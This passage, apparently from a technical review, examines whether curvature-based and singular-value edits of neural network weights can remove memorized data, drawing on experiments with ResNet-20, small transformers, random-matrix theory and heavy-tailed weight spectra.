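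They then trained the models on other people's details and asked for the removed ones again. The method with the correct locations leaked the fewest email addresses. But for phone numbers and driver's licences, the best existing method leaked equally little, so precise targeting isn't always necessary. The planted details were stored in randomly chosen individual weights, which may not resemble the directions that store naturally memorized text.

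None of these studies tested the curvature edit. It may be harder to undo than refusal training because it deletes parts of the weights, but it leaves the attention blocks and most of the MLP layers untouched. If the unedited weights still store part of a memorized passage, further training could restore the rest.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show that good test results don't prove a capability has been removed. They trained a small model on English and Korean, then tuned it until its outputs almost perfectly matched those of a model trained only on English. The tuned model still relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it. A randomly initialized network trained to copy the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Copying an edited model into a new network might therefore make the removal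 of recitation last longer, but it would take much more compute than the edit itself.

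## Does the separation hold with exact curvature and controlled memories?

The separation holds in small networks, but only in some layers, and for mislabelled photographs it depends heavily on which data are used to calculate the curvature. Bernstein and colleagues tested networks small enough for an exact calculation and chose in advance what the networks would have to memorize. This removes two uncertainties in the OLMo 2 experiments, which only approximated the curvature, using K-FAC, and did not control what the model memorized.

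### Projecting one layer at a time

Bernstein and colleagues trained two versions of ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10. One had 500 random-noise images added to its training set, and the other had wrong labels on 10% of its photographs. They trained each version until it got every training label right, including the ones it could only memorize. Each noise image had the mean and variance of one randomly chosen class and a label drawn independently at random, so its overall brightness and contrast gave no clue to its label.

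They then computed the exact Fisher matrix of each layer. The first layer of a standard ResNet-20 has only 432 weights (16 filters, each covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours), so its Fisher matrix is 432 by 432. Later layers are larger. The projection experiments took about 12 GPU hours per network, compared with one or two for training.

Let w be the list of all the weights in a layer, and let u₁, u₂, … be the eigenvectors of the Fisher matrix, from sharpest to flattest. The edit keeps the part of w that lies along the first k of them:

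w_k = (u₁·w)u₁ + (u₂·w)u₂ + … + (u_k·w)u_k

If k equals the number of weights, the edit changes nothing. Bernstein and colleagues varied k and measured accuracy at each value, usually editing only one layer. After each edit they re-estimated the batch normalization statistics, since deleting weights changes the scale of the activations. Unlike K-FAC directions, the exact eigenvectors don't have to be rank-one matrices.

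### Noise images

In the first layer, keeping about 45 directions was enough for near-maximum accuracy on ordinary training and test photographs. With only those directions, the network gave the memorized label to fewer than 30% of the noise images. Guessing would get 10%, so the edit removed most of these memories but not all.

The edit did not remove everything the network had memorized. The unedited network classified all of its training photographs correctly but only 84.3% of the test photographs, and some of that gap probably comes from memorizing unusual training images. Accuracy on both sets was close to its maximum after the edit, so most of the gap must have remained.

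The last layer showed no separation. Accuracy on training photographs, test photographs and noise images rose together as k increased, and the sharpest 5% or so of directions held nearly all the information the network needed for its predictions. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that the network's representations of photographs and noise have merged by this layer.

The first-layer result could come from how the images look rather than from memorization. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, while those in a noise image mostly vary independently, so the two kinds of image may depend on different first-layer filters whether or not the network has memorized them. Noise images have no true label, so accuracy can't show how the network treats noise images it hasn't memorized.

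A separation in the first layer also does not show that the memories are stored there. *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* found, with a different geometric method, that memorization occurs mostly in the deeper layers and barely affects the early ones. The two findings are compatible because later layers can recognize a memorized image only from the first layer's output, so removing the first-layer filters that respond to the image would break the memory wherever it is stored.

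### Flipped labels and the choice of data

Mislabelled photographs are a better test because they look like the other photographs. Bernstein and colleagues computed this network's Fisher matrix twice, once from only correctly labelled training images and once from a sample of the full training set, which included mislabelled ones.

| Part of the network | Fisher matrix from correctly labelled images | Fisher matrix from the full training data |
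|---|---|---|
| First layer | Separates, but some wrong labels remain | Separates similarly |
| Second-to-last convolutional layer | Separates, and many true labels return | Separates only weakly |
| All layers together | Separates | Does not separate |

Where the edit worked, the network lost the wrong labels, and its accuracy on the true labels of the mislabelled photographs rose well above chance. The same happened in the vision transformer that Merullo and colleagues edited. When all layers were edited together, this accuracy rose and then fell as k increased, presumably because the flatter directions restored the wrong labels.

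The Fisher matrix is computed without the labels in the data, so the two versions differ only in which images they include. Leaving out the mislabelled images removes their contribution to the curvature, so any direction used only for those images looks completely flat and the edit deletes it first.

Mislabelled images make up only a tenth of the training data, but they could contribute a large share of the curvature if the network is less confident about them. If each had ten times the curvature of a correctly labelled image, they would contribute slightly more than half of the total. Bernstein and colleagues do not report the network's confidence, so this is only one possible reason why the separation is less clear with the full data.

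Building the clean version requires knowing which labels are wrong, and someone trying to remove unknown memories would not know this. Images from outside the training set might solve this problem. The network cannot have memorized images it never saw, so using them would keep memorized images out of the average without anyone having to identify them. *The Evolution of the Fisher Information Matrix During Deep Neural Network Training*, a conference abstract by Goddard and Schwab, describes computing the Fisher matrix on held-out data. The new experiments do not report such a test.

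### Memorized tasks

The next experiment studies memorized rules instead of single memorized examples. It uses in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Each prompt contains pairs (x, y), where x is a list of five numbers and y = w·x. The hidden list w defines the task and stays the same throughout a prompt, and the model has to infer w to predict the last y.

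If the training prompts use only M different tasks, a model can succeed in two ways. It can solve for w, which takes five examples when there is no noise but works for any task. Or it can memorize the M training tasks and pick the one that best fits the prompt, which may take only one or two examples but fails on new tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) introduced this comparison for a noisy version of the problem in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Their transformers behaved like the memorizing solution when trained on up to about 64 tasks. Above roughly 16,000 to 33,000 tasks, further training moved them towards the general solution. Stronger weight decay lowered this threshold.

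When trained on few tasks, a model may learn the general solution and then lose it. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that in-context learning often appeared and then gave way to answers stored in the weights, while the training loss kept falling. Bernstein and colleagues saw the same pattern in a three-block transformer, whose performance on new tasks improved early in training and then got worse as it memorized the training tasks.

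They then projected each component of the overfitted model onto its sharpest directions. In the MLP of the second block, this worsened performance on the memorized tasks and improved it on new ones, closing about half the gap to the best performance the model had reached earlier in training. In every other component, including the attention layer of the same block, the projection worsened performance on both kinds of task.

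The edit includes no retraining, so at least part of the general solution must have remained in the weights, with the memorized tasks interfering. The edit has little practical advantage here, since stopping training early gives a better model, but the result shows that flat directions can hold memorized rules that never appear explicitly in the training data.

The difference between MLP and attention fits earlier work. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) studied a small transformer that had to label items either from memory or by finding a copy of the item in the prompt. They reproduced its main behaviour with a simplified model in which the MLP memorizes, attention copies, and their outputs are added together.

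That division is probably too simple for memorized tasks, because the model must identify the task from the whole prompt before using what it has stored. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) traced the circuit for a similar problem, in which the hidden task is one of a fixed set of random processes. The memorizing circuit needed both attention layers and both MLPs of a two-layer transformer. Editing one MLP can therefore disrupt a memory that also depends on attention.

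### Which images contribute to which directions?

If flat directions hold memories, each should get its curvature from few images, and those should mostly be memorized ones. Bernstein and colleagues test this with the participation ratio. Let Fᵢ be the Fisher matrix of image i alone. The image's contribution to the curvature along direction u_k is cᵢ = u_kᵀFᵢu_k, and for n images the participation ratio of the direction is

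Ψ = (Σ cᵢ)² / (n Σ cᵢ²)

If all 1,000 images contribute equally, Ψ is 1,000²/(1,000 × 1,000) = 1. If only 100 contribute, all equally, it is 100²/(1,000 × 100) = 0.1, and if only one does, it is 0.001. Ψ therefore measures the share of images that use a direction. A restricted version counts only one group of images in the numerator, to show which group dominates.

In the first layer of the network with noise images, the ratio fell about tenfold from the sharpest directions to the flattest. Photographs dominated the sharpest directions and noise images dominated the flattest, as expected from the averaging argument.

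This pattern disappeared in the network with flipped labels. Mislabelled and correctly labelled photographs contributed in a constant ratio across the spectrum, so the flat directions were not specific to the mislabelled ones. Yet keeping only the sharp directions of the same layer still damaged the network's predictions of the wrong labels more than its predictions of the right ones.

Memorized labels may simply be more fragile. A network may recognize a typical dog from many features, so losing a few does little harm, while a memorized wrong label has to override all those features and may be lost after a small disturbance. If so, deleting many other sets of directions would also damage recall of the wrong labels first. Bernstein and colleagues plot control runs that use singular vectors and random directions instead, but do not discuss how much of the effect these controls reproduce.

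The participation ratio may also miss a difference that is visible at another time or in another layer. Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, tracked the last-layer gradients of individual images during training and measured their effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions over which the gradients spread. The effective rank grew while the network was memorizing wrong labels and shrank once the network had fitted them.

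They then removed images one at a time to see which raised the effective rank most. For a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with half the labels wrong, about 95 of the top 100 images were mislabelled. For a vision transformer, about 69 were. Correctly labelled images with a high loss contributed almost nothing, so the ranking did not simply reflect how difficult the images were.

The two studies are compatible. Bathula and Joshi calculate gradients from the assigned labels, so a wrong label affects the result directly, and their signal is strongest partway through training. Bernstein and colleagues use a matrix that ignores the assigned labels, and they examine the first layer after the network has fitted everything. Even at the peak, only 8% of the mislabelled images' gradient variation in the ResNet18 lay outside the directions they shared with correctly labelled images. Mislabelled images seem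 to make heavier use of weak shared directions instead of having their own.

### Removing one image at a time

Bernstein and colleagues also reversed the procedure. They computed the Fisher matrix of a single image and deleted its sharpest directions, which most affect the network's prediction for that image. With ten classes, this matrix has at most nine directions with any curvature, because the ten class probabilities always add to 1. Deleting all nine therefore removes, to a first approximation, every direction that affects the prediction.

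Removing weight directions changed the model's predictions for noise images more easily than for photographs, and the gap widened as more directions were removed. Predictions for mislabelled photographs also changed more easily than those for correctly labelled ones, and they switched to the true label more often than they stayed on the false one. This edit relies on the loss for a memorized example being sharply curved in the directions that store it, whereas the main edit relies on the average loss being flat in those directions.

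The effect of deleting these directions on accuracy for other images shows how specific they are to one image. The table gives average accuracies after deleting nine directions from one image's Fisher matrix.

| Source of the nine directions | Images tested | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph | Test photographs | 84.3% | 83.1% |
| A photograph | Noise images | 100.0% | 99.9% |
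| A noise image | Test photographs | 84.3% | 83.4% |
| A noise image | Noise images | 100.0% | 75.6% |
| A mislabelled photograph | Test photographs | 73.4% | 72.4% |
| A mislabelled photograph | Mislabelled photographs (false labels) | 100.0% | 99.8% |

Deleting the directions of one noise image made the network forget the labels of about a quarter of all the noise images. So the network does not store each noise image in separate, perpendicular directions, contrary to the assumption in the simplest version of the averaging argument. The noise images share directions with one another but not with photographs. They make up only 1% of the training data, so a direction would stay fairly flat even if all 500 used it.

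The mislabelled photographs behave more like separate memories than the noise images do, since deleting the directions of one photograph barely affects the others. But the participation ratio fails to separate the mislabelled photographs from ordinary images. The noise images therefore give the clearest evidence that memorized data occupy the flat end of the spectrum, though they are also the weakest evidence that each memory has its own direction there.

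### The barcode model

Bernstein and colleagues analyse an exactly solvable linear model to see when deleting flat directions should help. Each example has r informative features, d "barcode" features and r labels. Informative feature j equals +μⱼ or −μⱼ, and its sign determines whether label j is +aⱼ or −aⱼ. The barcode features are random numbers with variance 1. They are unrelated to the labels but differ for every example, so the model can use them to tell examples apart.

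Each training label has the wrong sign with probability ρⱼ. A least-squares fit would ignore the barcode if it had unlimited data, but with n examples, some barcode features happen to line up with the wrong signs, and the fit uses them to reproduce those errors. A new example has a different barcode, which only adds noise to the prediction.

Deleting the barcode weights after training reduces the expected squared error on new, correctly labelled examples by

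ΔR = [Σⱼ 4aⱼ²ρⱼ(1 − ρⱼ)] × d / (n − r − d − 1)

The sum is the total variance of the label noise. Each label has d barcode weights, and each squared weight equals, on average, the label's noise variance divided by n − r − d − 1. This gives the rest of the formula, the factor d/(n − r − d − 1). With 1,000 examples, 10 informative features and 400 barcode features, the factor is 400/589, or about 0.68.

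Suppose every aⱼ is 1 and a tenth of the labels are wrong. The noise variance is then 10 × 4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 3.6, and deleting the barcode lowers the error by about 2.4, from roughly 2.9 to 0.5. For comparison, predicting zero for every label would give an error of 10. The benefit grows quickly with the number of barcode features:

| Barcode features | Factor | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.4 |
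| 400 | 0.68 | 2.4 |
| 800 | 4.2 | 15 |
| 900 | 10.1 | 36 |

The formula applies only when n − r is greater than d + 1. The model then has fewer features than examples, so unlike the ResNet-20, it cannot reproduce every wrong label. The barcode model therefore describes partial memorization.

### When useful features are lost

The formula also assumes that the barcode features are known, but a curvature edit uses only the spectrum. In this linear model, the curvature along a feature is proportional to the feature's average square, so the informative features with large μⱼ are sharp. However, the eigenvectors come from a finite sample, and chance correlations make some combinations of barcode features look sharper than they are.

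With 400 barcode features and 990 effective examples (n − r), noise alone produces curvatures up to (1 + √(400/990))², or about 2.7, although every barcode feature has a true variance of 1. An informative feature stands out from this noise only if its variance μⱼ² is above 1 + √(400/990), or about 1.64. Below that threshold, the feature mixes with the noise and its information spreads over many eigenvectors. For example, no curvature cutoff can keep a feature with a variance of 1.5 and discard the barcode, even though that feature's true curvature is higher than any barcode feature's.

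*Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* established this abrupt threshold for complex-valued data. *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) also gives the condition for real-valued data and notes that the threshold problem disappears as the number of examples grows relative to the number of features. With 10,000 examples instead of 1,000, the threshold here falls from 1.64 to 1.2.

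A feature below the threshold can still be important, because the size of the label, aⱼ, is independent of the size of the feature, μⱼ. A small feature can completely determine a large label, and in that case deleting flat directions removes real knowledge along with memorized noise.

The best cutoff depends on how many labels are wrong. When few are wrong, Bernstein and colleagues find that every deletion makes predictions worse. When more are wrong, the error is lowest at an intermediate cutoff, where the benefit of removing noise balances the loss of weak features. *Data coarse graining can improve model performance* (2025) finds a related trade-off in another solvable regression model, where discarding weakly relevant features before training can improve predictions even though this loses information.

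The barcode model does not explain how a local measurement of curvature can guide a large edit, because it uses linear regression, where the curvature is the same at every setting of the weights. For real networks, Bernstein and colleagues suggest that large movements along flat directions may change the network's behaviour only slightly, but they leave this for future work.

### Comparison with the larger models

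The two groups' results on layers conflict less than they first appear to. Merullo and colleagues got their best results in the vision transformer by editing the first and last MLP blocks, while the last layer of the ResNet-20 showed no separation. These last layers aren't equivalent, because the ResNet-20's is its classifier, while the transformer's last MLP block comes before its classifier. The closest match in the ResNet-20 is one of the last convolutional layers, and the second-to-last did show separation when the Fisher matrix came from clean data. In OLMo 2, the best layers were about three-quarters of the way through the model. There is not yet a rule for predicting which layers will work.

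The results on which data to use for the curvature are harder to reconcile. Merullo and colleagues do not report filtering wrong labels out of their curvature sample, yet their edit restored most of the true labels. In the ResNet-20, including mislabelled images weakened or removed the separation, except in the first layer. K-FAC may explain the difference, because it can make rarely used directions look flatter than they are. The architecture, training and amount of data also differ, so computing both K-FAC and exact curvature on the same ResNet-20 would be a more direct test.

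The text sample for the language models also came from training data, so it may include memorized passages. If the ResNet-20 result holds for language models, computing the curvature on text outside the training data could make the edit more selective.

Computing exact curvature was possible only because the networks were tiny. The transformer represents each token with 32 numbers and handles only synthetic regression problems, and the image classifier distinguishes ten kinds of object. Bernstein and colleagues warn that the differences between layers may change qualitatively in larger models, and that memories that have meaning or are spread across many examples may behave differently. Their calculations leave out correlations between layers. None of the experiments involves verbatim text or tests how duplication affects the curvature of a memory.

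## Can singular values alone tell learned content from noise?

The curvature edit needs a sample of data, and in the ResNet-20 experiments the choice of sample could determine whether the edit worked. Singular value decomposition avoids this choice because it needs only the weights. But telling learned content from noise also requires a baseline for how a matrix with no learned content looks. Random-matrix theory can supply that baseline because networks usually start training from random weights.

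### The spectrum of a random matrix

Take a matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is no larger than n, and fill it with independent random numbers with mean zero and variance σ². If the matrix is large, nearly all of its singular values ν lie between two edges:

ν± = σ√n · (1 ± √(m/n))

Between the edges, the Marchenko-Pastur law gives their density:

P(ν) = (n/m) · √((ν₊² − ν²)(ν² − ν₋²)) / (πσ²nν)

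For a random 1,000 by 4,000 matrix with entries of variance 1/4,000, σ√n is 1 and √(m/n) is 0.5, so the edges are 0.5 and 1.5. Each row has a length of about 1, and if the rows were exactly perpendicular, every singular value would be 1. Random rows overlap slightly, with a typical cosine of 0.016, and together these many small overlaps spread the singular values between 0.5 and 1.5. For a square matrix, the lower edge is zero.

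Now suppose training adds one rank-one part to the random matrix. Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, use formulas for how well the decomposition recovers such a part. For the 1,000 by 4,000 matrix, they give these limits, where the last column compares the added and recovered directions on the matrix's shorter side:

| Strength of the added part | Largest singular value | Squared cosine with the added direction |
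|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.50 (the edge) | 0 |
| 1 | 1.58 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 2.30 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 3.21 | 0.97 |

A part weaker than (m/n)^¼, about 0.71, leaves no visible trace in the spectrum, although it still affects the matrix's output. The barcode model has the same kind of abrupt threshold, below which features stay hidden.

### Randomness tests on trained networks

In *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) applied this standard to trained image classifiers. Their main example is a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, trained on CIFAR-10. Most singular values of its second hidden layer still fitted a slightly adjusted Marchenko-Pastur curve, and a few larger ones lay outside it.

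Thamm and colleagues also ran tests that don't depend on the exact shape of the curve. Neighbouring singular values of a random matrix are rarely very close together. The gap s between two neighbours, rescaled to average 1, has a density close to (πs/2)·exp(−πs²/4), which is zero at s = 0. They found no significant departure from this formula in 22 layers from several networks, including the large ImageNet classifiers AlexNet and VGG.

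A third property of random matrices is that the entries of a singular vector of length m follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√m. Thamm and colleagues found that, in most of the layers they tested, only the vectors with large singular values clearly departed from this curve. They infer that most of the weights remain random and that a few large singular values hold what the network has learned.

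A matrix can pass a randomness test and still contain learned information, as they acknowledge. If a network learned to copy another network with random weights, its own weights would look random even if the copy were perfect. One of their experiments shows the same problem on real images. They trained a network in a way that kept its weights very close to their starting values, and it classified 50.4% of test images correctly, compared with 55.2% after ordinary training. Its second hidden layer passed all the randomness tests, but resetting that layer to its initial weights lowered accuracy to 42.3%, so the layer had learned something the tests missed.

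Thamm and colleagues suggest analysing the change in the weights during training instead of the final weights. This requires the starting weights, which are easy to get for a fine-tuned model because they are the base model's weights. *Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) subtracts the base weights from the fine-tuned ones and deletes the smaller singular values of the difference. In three language models and four classification tasks, this made the models rely less on misleading cues in the fine-tuning data, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

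### Filtering out wrong labels

In *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2022), the same group asked where a network stores labels that it can only memorize. They shuffled some of the CIFAR-10 labels and trained two kinds of network. Every network fitted all of its training labels, but accuracy on test images fell as the noise increased:

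| Shuffled labels | Fully connected | Fully connected, trained longer | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 57.0% | 56.0% | 78.5% |
| 20% | 48.3% | 47.8% | 66.4% |
| 40% | 40.6% | 38.8% | 49.8% |
| 80% | 23.1% | 19.1% | – |
| 100% | 10.3% | – | 10.2% |

They then deleted singular values from smallest to largest and measured accuracy on the training labels. In one convolutional layer of the network trained on correct labels, accuracy held until they had deleted about 90% of the singular values. With fully shuffled labels, it dropped sharply after about 30%. The fully connected network behaved similarly, though the difference was smaller, and its results with 40% noise fell between the other two.

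Staats and colleagues conclude that large singular values hold the general rule, intermediate ones hold the memorized labels and the smallest hold nothing useful. In the fully connected network, only the top 14% of singular vectors failed the randomness test, and 40% label noise barely changed the result. The intermediate vectors passed the test even though the network needed them to reproduce the wrong labels. Shuffled labels follow no pattern, so the weights that store them may not have one either, and a randomness test may be unable to tell those weights from ones that training never changed.

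Deleting about 90% of the singular values improved test accuracy by up to 2.5% in a network trained with 40% label noise. This recovered only a small part of the 16 percentage points lost to the shuffled labels. Staats and colleagues improved the filter by also shrinking the large singular values, because random weights inflate them. In the example above, a part with a true strength of 1 appears with a singular value of 1.58. Both steps together raised accuracy by about 1% on average at 20% noise and by up to 6% at higher levels. The team chose the cutoffs on 2,000 held-out images and measured the improvement on 8,000 others.

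The boundary disappeared when Staats and colleagues trained the fully connected network for 500 epochs instead of 100. Both versions fitted all the training labels, but in the longer-trained network, test accuracy started to fall after fewer deletions, and no amount of filtering improved it. They interpret this as the rule and the noise mixing in the spectrum. If they are right, a cutoff based on singular values is least useful for networks that have trained long past the point of memorizing their data. The learning-rate schedules also differed, so the number of epochs may not be the only cause.

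### Choosing a cutoff

The filter for label noise needs held-out images to choose how much to delete. In *Enhancing Accuracy in Deep Learning Using Random Matrix Theory*, Berlyand, Sandier and colleagues (2023) instead delete singular values below the upper Marchenko-Pastur edge during training. They model the weight matrix as W = R + S, where R is random and S is what the network has learned, and assume that R does not help accuracy. On small image datasets, they removed many weights without losing accuracy, and fully connected networks became more accurate.

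The edge depends on the variance of the random part, which has to be estimated from the trained matrix. Nishikawa and colleagues compared two ways to estimate it. Bulk eigenvalue matching analysis fits the Marchenko-Pastur law to the middle of the spectrum, which in their experiments excluded the top and bottom fifths. Gaussian broadening smooths the list of singular values into a curve and fits the law to that curve.

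A cutoff's score is the average estimated squared cosine between each recovered direction and the learned direction it should represent, with more weight given to singular values far above the cutoff. In the first layer of a fully connected CIFAR-10 classifier, the two methods kept 226 and 260 of 1,024 singular values and scored 0.969 and 0.971. When applied to every layer of LeNet, a small convolutional network, both gave 76.3% accuracy. Choosing the better-scoring method for each layer gave 76.4% accuracy and 69.2% compression, compared with 72.6% accuracy and 32.0% compression for an existing compression method.

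The choice between the two estimators hardly matters in these networks. The score also correlated with test accuracy (0.85 to 0.93 across the networks and datasets), but both probably rise as more singular values are kept, which alone would produce some correlation. More importantly, the score is calculated on the assumption that the matrix is a learned part plus random noise, so it can't test whether the deleted part really is noise. For handwritten digits, deleting every singular value within the Marchenko-Pastur range could lower accuracy to 94.2%, about four points below the unedited networks.

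Even truly random weights can be necessary. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, trained an image classifier with its first two layers frozen at their random initialization. They then deleted the smaller singular values of those layers until 80% of the singular values' sum was gone. Accuracy fell from 46% to chance, whereas the same edit to a network with trained early layers lowered accuracy from 53.5% to 50%. The later layers had learned to use the output of the frozen layers, even though those layers were still random.

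### Small singular values in transformers

That study mainly concerns language models, for which the earlier view that small singular values are useless does not hold. Staats and colleagues examined BERT (an early language model), a Pythia model with 410 million weights, and Llama 3.1 8B. Some matrices in these models have singular values below the lower Marchenko-Pastur edge as well as above the upper one.

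This can happen because many transformer matrices are not square. A random matrix of 4,096 by 11,008 has edges at about 0.39 and 1.61 times σ√n, so none of its singular values starts near zero. A value well below the lower edge therefore suggests that training has weakened the matrix's response along the corresponding direction. In a square matrix, many singular values are close to zero from the start, so a small one is only weak evidence of such a change.

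To check whether these directions reflect the data, Staats and colleagues compared them with the activations entering each matrix. They subtracted the average activation, computed the covariance matrix and found its eigenvectors f₁, f₂, …, which are the main directions of variation. For each input singular vector vₖ, they computed

Oₖ = maxⱼ (vₖ · fⱼ)

where an overlap of 1 means that vₖ coincides with one of the eigenvectors. In a late up projection of BERT, with 768 input dimensions, the overlap exceeded 0.5 at both ends of the spectrum and was much lower in between. A random direction would reach only about 0.12.

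Pythia's up and down projections and Llama's gate and up projections often showed the same pattern. The spectra and overlaps of the attention-output matrices mostly stayed close to random. In Pythia, the large singular directions began to align with the activations within the first 1,000 training updates, but the small ones aligned only late in training.

Alignment alone does not show that a direction is useful, so Staats and colleagues also measured perplexity after deleting singular values. They divided the singular values of each matrix into tenths by size and deleted one tenth at a time from every Pythia matrix of a given type. Deleting the largest tenth raised perplexity most. But in the up and down projections, deleting the smallest tenth raised it more than deleting a tenth from the middle.

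They also fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short texts. Deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning kept the final accuracy within the variation between five training runs, but deleting it afterwards made accuracy fall sharply. According to the 2025 conference version of *Small Singular Values Matter*, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential part of the spectrum after fine-tuning.

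Staats and colleagues infer that small singular values become important mainly through fine-tuning, and warn that deleting them could undo a model's safety training. They use this to explain why LASER, which deletes small singular values without further training, sometimes improves a model, while other compression work found small singular values essential. But the BERT comparison could also be explained by the order of the steps, since fine-tuning can repair the damage only if the deletion comes first. The Pythia results also count against a strict version of the claim, since that model had no fine-tuning and still depended on its smallest singular values.

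Small singular values can also have a specific function. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) studies the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back. It finds that signals along the directions with the smallest singular values are responsible for attention sinks, tokens that attract attention from many other tokens. The models still predicted text well without sizeable parts of the singular spectrum, as long as the attention sinks remained.

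### When singular directions are also sharp

The K-FAC curvature along a singular direction uvᵀ is (uᵀGu)(vᵀAv), which depends on the activations (through A) and the gradients (through G) but not on the singular value. Ranking directions by curvature can therefore give a different order than ranking them by singular value.

For the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), the singular parts are A, along (1, 1), and B, along (1, −1). Suppose again that G has eigenvalues 4 and 1 for the two output neurons. The curvature of each part then depends on which direction most activations follow:

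| Part | Singular value | Curvature if activations mostly follow (1, 1) | Curvature if activations mostly follow (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 25 | 2.5 |
| B | 2 | 2.5 | 25 |

An SVD edit deletes part B in both cases. This removes the flatter part when most activations follow (1, 1), but the sharper part when they follow (1, −1). The two methods also divide the matrix differently, and their parts fully match only if the singular vectors are also eigenvectors of A and G.

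Each training step changes W by a multiple of gaᵀ, where a is an activation vector and g is a gradient, so the learned part of W builds up along directions in which activations often point. These directions tend to have both large singular values and high curvature, so the two measures at least partly match. Weight decay makes the match clearer by shrinking the random initial weights.

Haink (2023), in *Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices*, directly tested how well singular directions match Hessian eigenvectors in small image classifiers. The main example is a layer with 128 inputs and 64 outputs, which has 64 singular values. Haink wrote each singular part as a list of 8,192 numbers, one per weight, and measured its overlap with every eigenvector of the layer's Hessian.

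Singular components above the Marchenko-Pastur range overlapped mostly with the sharper eigenvectors, while those within it overlapped more with flatter ones. This pattern was clearer in a network trained with weight decay. Weight decay also helped singular vectors separate the two kinds of images in the vision transformer. A convolutional layer of LeNet showed a similar pattern.

The match covers a broad range of sharp directions, not just the few sharpest. Haink found that the layer's weights had their largest components along roughly the 500th to 2,000th eigenvectors. Keeping only the eigenvectors with large components preserved accuracy, so even some of the sharpest directions could be removed. This supports including the size of the weight component in a pruning score, as *EigenDamage* does. But the classifier reached only about 44% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its layer is thousands of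 times smaller than one in OLMo 2.

The small singular values in transformers are a likely exception to the match. If activations vary a lot along a direction that later layers don't need, training may weaken the matrix's response to it. A singular value of 0.2 with a typical activation of 10 produces an output of 2, while a singular value of 1 with an activation of 0.5 produces 0.5. Removing the smaller singular value would therefore delete the direction that contributes more to the output. The overlap measured by Staats and colleagues does not show how often this happens, because it counts a match with any activation eigenvector, including those along which activations hardly vary.

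### Suppressing recitation without sorting the text

The partial match may explain why the SVD edit of OLMo 2 suppresses recitation about as well as the curvature edit, even though singular directions do not sort memorized from clean text in any consistent order. The SVD edit works if the half of the gate projection's singular directions that it deletes contains enough of what the model uses for recitation, regardless of the order within that half.

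The order of singular directions with nearly equal singular values probably means little, because a tiny change in the matrix can rotate those directions a long way. The matrix with rows (2.001, 0) and (0, 1.999) has singular vectors along the two axes. The matrix with rows (2, 0.001) and (0.001, 2) has the same singular values, but its singular vectors lie along (1, 1) and (1, −1). If a random 1,000 by 4,000 matrix is scaled so that its 1,000 singular values lie between 0.5 and 1.5, they are only about 0.001 apart on average. Individual singular directions in this range depend heavily on chance, so a direction used by one memorized passage is likely to be spread over many of them.

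The edit may also work partly by causing general damage. In the same random matrix, the smaller half of the singular values accounts for about 29% of the sum of all the squared singular values. Deleting that half removes about 29% of the squared length of the output for a typical input, memorized or not. This may disrupt exact recitation of 48 tokens more than it disrupts ordinary prediction.

In the vision transformer, SVD restored fewer true labels than the curvature edit, as expected if the deleted singular directions also carried some of the network's general knowledge. The directions deleted from OLMo 2's gate projection may also carry some general knowledge, since the smallest singular directions of Llama's gate projections align with the activations.

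## Does the shape of a weight spectrum show how much a network has memorized?

Deleting every singular value below a cutoff assumes that learned content and noise fall on different sides of it. Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, found that this is roughly true of small or old networks, but that larger ones such as AlexNet and Inception have no cutoff that separates signal from noise. They instead describe a layer by the overall shape of its spectrum, and call their theory heavy-tailed self-regularization. Later studies use the spectrum's shape to look for overfitting or leaks of training data from the weights alone.

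### Heavy tails

For a weight matrix W with N rows, the theory uses the eigenvalues λ of WᵀW/N, which are the squared singular values of W divided by N. Their distribution is the spectral density of the layer. In a random matrix, it follows the Marchenko-Pastur law and stops at a sharp upper edge. Training stretches the upper end into a long tail, which the theory describes as a power law:

ρ(λ) ∝ λ^(−α)

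The number of eigenvalues above λ then falls in proportion to λ^(−(α − 1)). Doubling λ leaves an eighth as many eigenvalues above it if α is 4, half as many if α is 2, and 93% as many if α is 1.1. A small α means a heavy tail, in which a few huge eigenvalues make up much of the sum of all the eigenvalues.

Martin and Mahoney sort spectra into six phases, which they count as "5+1" because the last is pathological:

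| Phase | Appearance of the spectrum |
|---|---|
| Random-like | Matches a random matrix |
| Bleeding-out | A few eigenvalues start to pass the upper edge |
| Bulk+spikes | Clear outliers stand above a random bulk |
| Bulk-decay | The bulk itself starts to lose its random shape |
| Heavy-tailed | A long tail with no boundary between signal and noise |
| Rank-collapse | One or a few eigenvalues dominate and the rest nearly vanish |

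Martin and Mahoney changed the weight spectra of a small AlexNet's fully connected layers from random-like to heavy-tailed by cutting the batch size, the number of examples per training step, from 500 to 2. Test accuracy rose as the batch size fell. An extreme penalty on large weights produced rank collapse. They therefore interpret a heavier tail as a sign of stronger regularization, meaning a stronger pull towards simple solutions, and rank collapse as a sign of too much regularization.

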